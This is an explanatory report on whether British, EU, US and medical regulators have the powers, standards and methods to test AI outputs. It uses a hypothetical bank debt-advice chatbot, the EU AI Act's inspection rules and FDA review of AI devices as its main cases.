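# Requiring sector regulators to test and verify AI model outputs: feasibility, standards and limits

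## What does it mean for a sector regulator to verify AI outputs?

A sector regulator is a public body that oversees one field, such as medicines, banking or road vehicles. Some governments, including the United Kingdom's, have decided against a separate regulator for artificial intelligence (AI). They have published broad principles, such as safety and fairness, and left the existing sector regulators to apply them. A further proposal would have these regulators check what AI produces, either by testing it themselves or by making firms test it and hand over the results.

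A customer who has fallen behind on her debts might tell her bank's chatbot that she has missed two credit card payments, that her employer has cut her hours and that she does not know which bill to pay first. The chatbot might suggest a repayment plan, explain what will happen to her interest, or send her to a debt adviser. This example is hypothetical, but firms are already testing AI for debt resolution and financial advice. They are doing so through AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI with support from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers. The first group of firms included NatWest, Monzo and Santander.

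If anyone checks a bank chatbot's answers, it is mostly the bank. The FCA holds the bank responsible for how it treats the customer, but no supervisor reads the conversations. It is less obvious what a checker would compare the answers with. Under FCA rules that MoneyAge described in *FCA urges credit card firms to review approach to debt customers*, a card company must show "forbearance and due consideration" to customers who cannot afford the repayment options it proposes, which could mean reducing, waiving or cancelling interest. The company must also meet the Consumer Duty, a more general standard of care. In a letter to debt advice firms, *Implementing the Consumer Duty for the Debt Advice Portfolio*, the FCA called it a "more outcomes-focused approach to consumer protection". An experienced supervisor can read one transcript and form a view on whether the bank showed due consideration,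 but before a computer can mark ten thousand test conversations, somebody has to decide which answers count as due consideration.

A fact-check would miss a chatbot's failure to recognise that a customer is in financial trouble, because every sentence of its reply can still be true. Financial Reporter's *Chatbot services failing to pick up on signs of financial distress* describes research in which 73% of customers who used live chat felt that the firm had picked up signs of financial difficulty, compared with 57% of those who used a chatbot. These are customers' impressions, and the two groups may have differed to begin with, but the gap points to this kind of failure.

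### Models, systems and outputs

The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. Instead of building its own, a bank can use a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many firms build their products. The system is the model and everything around it: the bank's instructions, the account data and tables of charges that the chatbot draws on, the filters that block some replies, the staff who take over hard cases, and the customers. The output is what the model returns for one input. The chatbot's output is a message, but in other fields an output may be a credit score, a diagnosis or an action such as braking.

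These distinctions affect where a checker should look. If the chatbot quotes last year's late fee, the model may have correctly used an out-of-date table, and a regulator that tested only the model would find nothing wrong. A regulator that examined the whole system in April would know little about what customers are using in August if the supplier replaced the model in July.

Verification means checking outputs or behaviour against a stated requirement. If the bank requires the chatbot never to quote an interest rate other than the one in the customer's contract, anyone with the contracts and transcripts can verify whether it complies. Validation means checking that a system serves its purpose in real use. For this chatbot, that means checking whether people come away understanding their options and with debts they can manage. A chatbot can meet every written requirement and still fail validation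 because nobody wrote down an important one, and spotting distress is a likely example. Much of what people want from "verifying outputs" is validation, which is harder to do from a regulator's office.

### Three different checks

A regulator could examine a single output, the model's behaviour over many inputs, or the firm's own process of testing. The results can disagree.

A debt specialist reads the chatbot's reply to the woman who missed two payments and finds it accurate and considerate, so the output passes. But the specialist learns little about what the chatbot would have told her if she had phrased the question differently. In *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026), the Royal Statistical Society, the British professional body for statisticians, warns that financial AI may change its recommendation after a small change in the input, without the user knowing.

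The reverse also happens. Imagine that testers put 1,000 made-up customers to the chatbot and judge 980 of the replies acceptable. If the bank had fixed 95% beforehand as its acceptance threshold, the score that separates a pass from a fail, the chatbot passes comfortably. Twenty of the replies were still bad, and a real customer who receives one of those gets no benefit from the average. It is worse if the 20 failures all fall on people who write in broken English, since a high overall score would then conceal a fairness problem. (How far 1,000 cases support a conclusion about the next million conversations is a separate, statistical matter.)

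Suppose an inspector looks only at the bank's testing process. She finds a written plan, a named senior manager, signed results and a log of incidents. But the bank took its test questions from a standard set, in which each customer has one debt and describes it in full sentences, while real customers have five debts and write in fragments. The bank passes the inspection even though its chatbot fails with real customers. A small lender might have no test plan but a chatbot that happens to give good advice. It would fail the inspection even though its customers do fine, at least until an update makes the chatbot worse and nobody at the firm notices.

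A law that told regulators to "test AI outputs" could mean several things, and their costs would differ widely. Reading individual outputs suits complaints. Testing behaviour requires access to the system and a way to mark thousands of answers. Inspecting the process is probably cheapest and closest to what supervisors already do. The Royal Statistical Society observes that regulators typically look at processes and outcomes and may lack the tools to interpret how a statistical model behaves. If regulators took the law to mean more inspection of paperwork, a government could adopt the proposal in name and change little.

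### Who does the checking

The British arrangement dates from March 2023, when ministers published a white paper, a statement of intended policy. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), they gave regulators five principles to apply within their existing remits:

- Safety, security and robustness. AI systems should work safely, securely and reliably throughout their lives, and those responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
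- Appropriate transparency and explainability. The people concerned should know how, when and for what purpose an organisation uses AI, and should be able to make sense of its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness. AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance. Organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility.
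- Contestability and redress. Where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

All five are high-level principles, meaning broad requirements that specify no measure or pass mark. Ministers kept them broad deliberately. They wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so that a chatbot sorting queries for an online clothes shop would not face the same rules as a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. They argued that each field's regulator knows its risks best, and that a new cross-sector AI regulator would bring "complexity and confusion". They also kept the principles out of statute at first, and expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to them only if experience showed a need.

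The UK government's white paper contains a mild version of the testing proposal. Under the safety principle, regulators may require firms to test a system regularly or to carry out due diligence on how it functions. Regulators don't have to require testing, and the firms would do it themselves. The government also conceded that the principles can conflict. For example, it may be hard to assess whether an algorithm's outputs are fair without sensitive personal data about the people concerned. A bank cannot easily find out whether its chatbot serves disabled customers worse if it does not know which customers are disabled.

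Under this design, the FCA applies its existing rules to the debt chatbot. Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises* reports that the regulator has matched those rules to each of the five principles and has told the firms under its stricter accountability regime that their senior managers answer for any use of AI in their areas. The law firm adds that the Labour government has kept the sectoral approach it inherited from the Conservatives. Ministers have become less sure that this approach will last. In September 2026 a government spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework "will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). By December the government planned to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing any dedicated AI law, Business Quarter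 reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The European Union has one law, the AI Act, that covers all sectors. According to the Royal Statistical Society's summary, the Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, and providers must meet requirements on risk management, transparency, documentation, human oversight and performance before these systems go into service. A bank in the EU would first ask whether the Act counts its chatbot as high-risk, while a bank in Britain would start with the rules on how to treat customers in debt.

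A "hub and spoke" design lies between these. Sector regulators, the spokes, keep the decisions in their own fields, and a central body, the hub, supports them. The hub might develop test methods, employ specialists whom no single regulator could keep busy, and notice when a product falls between two remits. The FCA would still judge the debt chatbot, but it could borrow test conversations and the people to run them from the hub. The 2023 white paper included a limited version of this, with a set of functions inside government to monitor the framework, assess risks across the economy and support trials of new products. Ministers stressed that these functions did not amount to a new regulator.

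Critics think that is too weak. At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complained that no single body co-ordinates them, and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, also wants a dedicated regulator, with the power to make developers give access to their models for testing and to set conditions for public release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Those powers would go well beyond supporting sector regulators. Whichever design a country picks, somebody still has to decide how often a debt chatbot may be wrong.

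### The statisticians' case

The fullest recent argument for better testing within the sectoral model is the Royal Statistical Society's paper of 8 July 2026. The society declines to choose between the British and European designs, though it sees sense in the British view that AI carries different risks in a hospital, a school and a bank. It complains that regulators have been slow to recognise AI as a statistical technology. Outputs vary, performance drifts, and a system that does well for one population can do badly for another. A few rich companies train the models, far from where people use them, and update them often. The society therefore considers one-off approval weak oversight and thinks regulators need something closer to continuous measurement.

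Five recommendations follow from this, and the one that would change most is giving regulators the power to make firms generate evidence about high-risk systems. The society argues that existing records are not enough because they show only what happened, and firms often have little incentive to look for harm. In the debt chatbot case, the bank's logs contain the woman's question and the reply she got, but not the reply she would have got had she owed twice as much or written in her second language. Someone has to test for that, and at present the bank may prefer not to know. The society's own examples of such tests are trying to re-identify patients from an anonymised health dataset and assessing how reliable an AI tutor's guidance is.

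Two other recommendations concern the quality of the evidence. Under the first, regulators should expect firms to evaluate AI in the settings where people use it, including how its performance differs between groups and changes over time, and the government should fund research into methods and publish a practical handbook for the public sector. Under the second, regulators should build their own statistical expertise through dedicated teams, shared pools of specialists or common frameworks. The shared pools would take Britain some way towards a hub.

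The society also wants one part of government to take responsibility for uses of AI that no regulator covers, which seem to include AI tutors in English schools. It asks regulators to give organisations that buy AI clear statistical guidance. At a minimum, a bank buying a chatbot should be able to check that someone has evaluated it in its real setting, that auditors can see the policy decisions that guide its behaviour, and that there is a way to test, before a replacement model goes live, whether it is as good as the old one.

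The society bases its argument on three case studies, in health data, education and finance. It does not report how often regulators have let through AI systems that later failed, or what its recommendations would cost. Statisticians might also be expected to recommend more statistics, but the case for the evidence-generating power seems to hold regardless, since it rests on a fact about logs. Scope is a harder problem. The society accepts that it is "neither feasible nor desirable" for the FCA to regulate every AI system that firms use, and it reserves the new power for high-risk systems without defining the term. It calls the consequences of poor financial advice potentially life-changing, which suggests that the debt chatbot would qualify. A tool that drafts the bank's internal memos presumably would not, but many systems fall between these two examples.

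Most firms would therefore have to rely on guidance, which the FCA has begun to provide. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). Firms had welcomed the promise of no AI-specific rules but found it hard to tell how existing rules applied to new uses, according to a law firm's briefing in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

Three questions remain about the debt chatbot and similar systems. Does a regulator have the legal powers, staff and access to models owned by other companies that it needs to check them? What standard would it apply, given that "forbearance and due consideration" has no numerical threshold? If the chatbot passes, how much would anyone know about how it will behave in later conversations?

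## Which legal powers would regulators need?

A regulator can compel a firm to act only where a statute allows it. If the FCA suspects that a bank's debt chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in broken English, a power to read the bank's files would not let it make the bank test the chatbot.

### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

The mildest power is to require information or documents, which section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA do with authorised firms. For the chatbot, these would include the bank's test results, complaints, conversation logs and contract with the model's supplier. They would show what the bank knew and how thoroughly it had checked. But the FCA would learn little about its suspicion from them if the bank had never compared the chatbot's answers to fluent and broken English.

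To get that comparison, the regulator has to make the bank run it, perhaps by putting the same 500 debt problems to the chatbot in both kinds of English. The Royal Statistical Society wants regulators to have this power over high-risk systems, and Britain already has a version of it for the largest technology companies. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can require a company it has designated as having "strategic market status" to perform a specified demonstration or test. The company still runs the test on itself, so the test's usefulness depends heavily on how closely the regulator specifies the cases and the marking.

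A regulator that distrusts a firm's own test results can bring in a third-party assessor, a body that is neither the developer nor the regulator. Section 166 of the 2000 Act lets the FCA obtain a report from a "skilled person", often an accountancy or consulting firm, at the bank's expense. The assessor can repeat the bank's tests, interview its staff and judge whether the results are reliable. However, it can mostly examine only what the bank can, and a bank that buys its model from another company may be able to examine very little of it.

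Direct access to the model avoids that problem. An evaluator can send thousands of inputs that bypass the bank's filters, compare last month's version with this month's, and work out whether a fault lies in the model or in the bank's instructions. Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission this kind of access to general-purpose models.

Regulators that test a product themselves can choose the questions, keep them secret and mark the answers, which makes it hard for the firm to prepare. EU Regulation 2019/1020, on market surveillance, lets national authorities acquire products under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them. How much formal power a regulator needs for testing depends on the system. Anyone can type questions into a public chatbot, so a regulator could test one with hardly any formal power. A credit-scoring system isn't open to the public, so a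 regulator would need the lender's cooperation or an order to test it.

The strongest power is to refuse or withdraw approval. When a product needs approval before sale, the firm has to show that it works, and the regulator can refuse if a test is missing. Without that requirement, the regulator has to find the fault itself. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise self-driving vehicles and later suspend or withdraw the authorisation. In the US, many medical AI products need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration before sale. The FCA can restrict what a bank does, but the bank's chatbot needs no approval of its own.

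### What the EU AI Act lets authorities inspect

The EU AI Act divides most of these powers among several authorities. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, oversee most AI systems. These are often existing sector regulators. For example, the authority for medical devices normally oversees AI inside those devices, and the financial supervisor normally oversees high-risk AI that a bank uses in its financial services. Similar bodies do the checking in Britain, but the AI Act gives the EU authorities extra powers.

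Article 74 of the text that the EU adopted in 2024 gives these authorities full access, including remote access, to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets that its provider used to train, validate and test it, as far as their work requires. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. To get the source code, an authority must give reasons and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the checks that it could make from data and documents, or found them insufficient.

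Article 77 applies to bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. If an equality body suspects that a recruitment tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, it can obtain the documentation that the Act requires. If the documents aren't enough to show whether it does, the equality body depends on the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing. The authority must do so within a reasonable time of the equality body's request and involve it closely.

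Article 92 lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate what the Act calls general-purpose AI models, roughly the same thing as foundation models. The office can do this if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks on a European scale. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine, and under Article 93 the Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. National authorities have no such power over the model that a bank's chatbot runs on. If missing information about that model holds up their investigation of a high-risk system, they can ask the AI Office for help.

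All of this happens after a product reaches the market. Before sale, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, including those that score borrowers, sort job applicants or grade students, the provider does the assessment itself, and no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. The provider reviews its own quality management and technical documentation and signs a declaration. Biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, a third-party assessor designated by a national authority, unless the provider has followed the relevant technical standards. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through the assessment that product law already requires, often with a notified body. The AI Office assesses some systems built on general-purpose models.

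### What applies in December 2026

How much of this an authority can use today depends on the timetable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems just before most of them were due to start. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), which its staff updated in October 2026, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, give the dates:

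| Start date | Rules | Applies on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on prohibited practices | Yes |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models; governance; penalties, except fines on those providers | Yes |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement of the rules already in application | Yes |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on generating non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material; transparency duties for generators of synthetic content already on the market before August | Yes |
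| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | No |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | No |

The stand-alone group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes. Member states had to set up their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), so these bodies should exist well over a year before they can enforce the Act's requirements for credit-scoring systems. Until providers have to write compliance documents, a right to inspect them is of little use to an authority. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission gained the power to demand access to leading models on 2 August. In December 2026 the EU can therefore compel access to a leading foundation model,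 while a financial supervisor that wants to examine a lender's scoring system has to rely on financial law.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. It must then meet the full set of duties, including conformity assessment, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. This may encourage suppliers to launch early and then change their systems as little as possible. Cuatrecasas also reports that the Commission wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on whether technical standards were ready. The Council and Parliament refused and set fixed dates, which give suppliers certainty but risk another postponement if the standards are late again.

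### What twenty jurisdictions have written into law

Few other places have gone this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore, for rules on general-purpose AI. It leaves out the US and China because it covers only jurisdictions that are not home to a developer of the most capable models. The team chose the sample for regional spread and for languages its members could read, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole.

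Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers worked from original legal texts, using AI for part of the extraction. They normally made one record for each section of a law, strategy or guidance document, noting who had to do what, at what stage, and with what legal force. They counted a provision as evaluation or verification only if it specified who should measure or check something and what they should measure or check. They did not count a duty to carry out an annual audit, for example, if it left out what the audit should examine. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded an absence. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

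The search produced 136 evaluation and verification provisions in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Six of them are in binding law. Two of the six reach the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which makes providers of the riskiest general-purpose models test them, and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act. Another covers the AI Office's own assessments before sale, and a Brazilian judicial resolution requires audits of the impact assessments for AI in courts. The remaining two impose no evaluation on anyone. (The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on a developer, which is hard to square with its own count of the Korean law.)

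Self-assessment appears in 90 of the 136 provisions, about two thirds. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some of these are also among the 90 because they offer a choice. Eleven jurisdictions have a government evaluation body, but by the study's count only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory mandate.

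Sector regulators have more power to demand tests than the six binding provisions alone would give them. Schwab and colleagues left out general laws that do not single out general-purpose AI, and the FCA's powers to demand documents and commission reports come from a law of that kind. Their own examples of independent checking come largely from regulators with older powers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for instance, uses its authority over licensed financial firms to call for annual outside cybersecurity reviews of their AI suppliers. Counting only binding provisions can also understate the pressure on firms. A Japanese interviewee told the team that companies treat ministry guidance as an instruction to obey. Still, the finding about self-assessment matters for the testing proposal, because a government that copied the usual wording would probably end up with firms assessing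 themselves.

### A duty to consider and a duty to test

British ministers want regulators to have due regard to five principles, which in law means considering them properly. A regulator that thinks seriously about fairness, one of the five, but gives it little weight and decides on other grounds has complied. A court would usually check whether the regulator had considered the principle and let the regulator decide how much weight to give it.

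A duty to test would give a regulator much less discretion. If an Act required the FCA to test a sample of debt chatbots every year, the FCA would break the law if it skipped a year, even if it had other priorities. If the duty fell on banks instead, the FCA could punish a bank for failing to test but would not have to run any tests itself. If the Act only gave the FCA a *power* to require tests, nobody would have to test until the FCA used it.

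British regulators have no general statutory duty to test AI, and no statutory duty to have regard to the five principles. Pinsent Masons writes that regulators must carry out their functions with due regard to the principles, but that obligation comes from government policy, because ministers chose in 2023 not to put the principles in statute. The firm also notes that the FCA has a duty, which is statutory, to support the growth and international competitiveness of the UK economy. A bank that complains that a testing programme is slow and expensive can therefore cite an Act of Parliament, while the AI principles rest only on a policy paper. Protecting consumers is also one of the FCA's statutory objectives and ranks above growth, which makes the conflict less stark.

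Lord Holmes of Richmond proposed a general law on AI, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which he introduced in the House of Lords in 2023 and again in 2025. The bill would have created an AI Authority, required it to look for gaps between regulators' responsibilities, and set out a principle that businesses should test their AI thoroughly. It would also have required businesses to allow audits by auditors accredited by the Authority. It was a private member's bill, without government sponsorship, and has not become law.

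Parliament has been more willing to legislate for a single sector. Before ministers authorise a vehicle under the Automated Vehicles Act, they must be satisfied that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Act does not prescribe a test, but it's hard to see how ministers could be satisfied without test results.

A duty to test would protect testing from changes in priorities or tight budgets. But it could also tie a regulator to the systems the drafters had in mind, and a regulator short of money might meet it with a quick, undemanding test. It seems better to start with a power to require tests and a duty to report publicly on how often the regulator uses it. Parliament could then see whether the regulator was neglecting the power before deciding whether to make its use compulsory.

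### AI tutors and marking tools in English schools

New powers help only if some regulator's remit covers the subject. The Royal Statistical Society found no regulator with clear responsibility for AI tutors and marking tools in English schools. An AI tutor infers from a few answers what a pupil understands and uses that guess to plan later lessons, so mistakes can compound. The society says that current tutors may mark an answer wrong because the pupil skipped a step, and that they typically don't show how confident they are. Marking tools can be systematically biased if their accuracy depends on the kind of answer a pupil gives.

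An AI maths tutor might repeatedly reject a girl's correct answers because she works in her head and doesn't show her working, then move her down to easier material. Ofsted inspects the quality of education in schools, so an inspector might notice that she was bored and ask the head teacher why the school chose the tool. But the inspection would not cover the company that sells the tutor, and the head teacher may have little to show beyond the sales material. Ofqual oversees qualifications and assessment, so it would have an obvious interest if an exam board used AI to mark national exams, but much less if a teacher used it to mark homework.

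Neither body has an explicit mandate to assess how reliable AI is in teaching and assessment. That leaves individual teachers to judge, and the society believes they lack the information and tools to do so consistently. Meanwhile, the government is backing the introduction of AI tutors.

The society would make either the technology department or the AI Security Institute responsible for closing such gaps. That body would choose a regulator for each case, or report that none fits, and would check at fixed intervals whether the chosen regulator had the statistical skill for the job. For AI tutors, the regulator would also need power over suppliers. If Ofsted could question only schools, it would be asking people who have never seen the test results, which may not exist.

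Health research has a different problem because oversight is split among several bodies. The Information Commissioner's Office oversees anonymisation, the Health Research Authority ethics, and the medicines regulator AI that counts as a medical device, while National Health Service bodies set rules for access to data. The society found that none of them is responsible for how reliably AI behaves in research. Giving them all more powers would not settle which one should run the test.

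The EU's list of high-risk uses includes education. From December 2027, suppliers of marking tools in the EU will have to assess their own products, and national authorities will be able to inspect the evidence. Suppliers to schools in England face no equivalent deadline.

### Testing at the centre in the United States

In 2026 the United States assigned its new testing work to central government. An executive order in June directed a group of agencies to develop a classified method for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity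 Order* (2026) emphasises that the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision on which models are covered.

The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that it had little choice, because mandatory licensing would need statutory authority and the order invokes none. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw them from public use until July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. Developers seem to have good reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme after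 the government took a competitor's products off the market.

The administration completed the framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal journal Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who may see it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles present one critic's case rather than independent findings. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) separately confirmed in September that the text was unpublished.

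Sector regulators still have to address nearly every AI risk except hacking. A bank supervisor can't learn from a model's score on a classified cyber test whether the model gives sound debt advice, and a health regulator can't learn from it whether the model misses tumours. These regulators get their powers from their own statutes, which an executive order cannot enlarge. An executive order also can't require a developer to run tests for a bank supervisor that has no legal authority over the developer.

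Regulators might still get access to models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body that has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In principle, it could run a bank supervisor's test questions on a new model before release. But *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) noted in May that it had concentrated largely on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. To test models for debt advice or school marking, it would have to widen its work and get the developers to agree.

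## How do medical regulators judge AI?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long reviewed medical AI before sale. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. Medical Device Network reported a total of 1,250 in autumn 2025. A "device" can be software alone, and most of the authorised products analyse medical images, for example by marking a possible tumour on a mammogram.

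### What "reasonable assurance" requires

The American legal standard is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", and FDA regulations define both parts. A device meets the safety part when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate instructions and warnings. It meets the effectiveness part when the evidence shows that it will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for.

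Neither definition sets an acceptable error rate. A tumour detector that misses one cancer in ten could meet the standard if its benefits outweigh that risk, and a missed cancer does not by itself show that the FDA was wrong to authorise the detector. The standard is a high-level principle, much like the FCA's "due consideration", but FDA reviewers have spent decades applying it to particular products.

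The manufacturer runs the tests and the FDA reviews them. The company chooses the cases, pays for the study and submits the results. Reviewers examine the study's design, the results and the proposed labelling, ask for more information if they are unsatisfied, and then decide. They don't normally run the software on a secret set of scans of their own.

The amount of evidence the FDA requires depends on a device's route to market. 24x7 Magazine, a trade publication on medical equipment maintenance, lists three routes: 510(k), de novo and premarket approval. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. De novo is for new devices that pose low or moderate risk and have no suitable product to be compared with. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, is the most demanding and usually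 involves clinical trials.

For software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, a 510(k) submission would typically describe the intended users and patients and report a test on scans the developers had kept out of the training data. The company would compare the software's answers with those of expert readers and report how many strokes it caught and how many healthy patients it flagged. If the software is meant to help doctors read scans better, the FDA may also want a study in which the same doctors read scans with and without it. But the company doesn't generally have to show that stroke patients recover better as a result, and the maker of the older product used for comparison in the submission may not have had to either.

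### What the authorised devices had been tested on

The FDA publishes a summary for most of the devices it authorises. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj, Shiri and colleagues, 2025) uses the summaries for 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 to examine what the standard means in practice. It found a clinical performance study for 505 of them, or 56%. For another 218, the summary stated that there had been none. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning the company ran its software on old records, and 12 were randomised trials.

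Fewer studies gave results for separate groups of patients, with 145 of the 505 reporting them by sex and 117 by age. The earlier *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found that 3.6% of the summaries for 692 devices reported patients' race or ethnicity. A hospital usually couldn't tell from the public record whether a skin cancer detector works badly on dark skin.

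A public summary is shorter than the file that reviewers saw, so the FDA may have had subgroup results that were never published. The low numbers are therefore better evidence of what doctors and hospitals can check than of what the agency knew. Still, the FDA has acknowledged that companies evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will perform as conditions in a clinic change, according to Medical Device Network.

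Recalls offer a rough check on whether thin evidence matters. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel, Favorito and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 authorised devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Devices with no reported clinical validation had worse recall records. That doesn't prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls, since companies that skip clinical studies may also be careless in other ways. A recall may also involve only a software patch, and faults in a poorly monitored device may never lead to a recall. Still, a realistic trial before sale might have caught at least some of the faults that surfaced in the first year.

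### A randomised trial in Sweden

Randomised trials can provide much stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. The researchers randomly assigned the women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in much of Europe. In the other group, AI software first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

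The researchers also followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of the cancers eventually found in their group at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial's main aim was to show that the AI group did not do appreciably worse on this measure, and it succeeded. An interim analysis had already found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

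This design avoids weaknesses of a test on old scans. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, the radiologists were making real decisions about patients, and the follow-up found cancers that nobody had seen on the scan. The trial also tested the whole system, including how radiologists respond to a risk score. But no regulator required the trial, and the software was already on sale when it began.

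The trial was large, but it provides limited evidence about how well the AI would work in other hospitals. It took place in one region of Sweden with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not record the women's ethnicity. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so an American hospital would be comparing the AI with a different standard practice. A hospital with older machines or less experienced radiologists might get better or worse results than the Swedish ones.

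Later versions of the software are a further problem. The trial enrolled 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022, and the full results appeared in January 2026. A hospital that buys the product now will probably get a newer version, which may well be better but which the trial did not test. Repeating a trial of that size for each update would be impractical, because the next update would arrive long before the results.

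### Change plans approved in advance

The FDA handles updates mainly through predetermined change control plans. A company generally needs a new authorisation to make a significant change to its device. In a plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original device, and the company can then make those changes without a new authorisation, provided they pass the tests in the plan. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its stroke-detection software on scans from a new type of scanner, provided the new version detects at least as many strokes as the old one on a fixed set of test cases.

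The first plans appeared in 2020, years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert. They suit a company that controls its own model and knows roughly what it will change, but are much less suited to a product built on another developer's foundation model, which that developer may change for reasons unrelated to medicine.

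### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The agency states on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for what companies should submit. It also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Formal guidance could be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance followed several years later.

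It is unclear whether any generative AI device is already on the market. The health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised none. But Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA cleared a product in December 2025, made by the company UpDoc, that uses a large language model. Both may be right, depending on what counts as generative AI, because Innolitics says the product converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol underneath.

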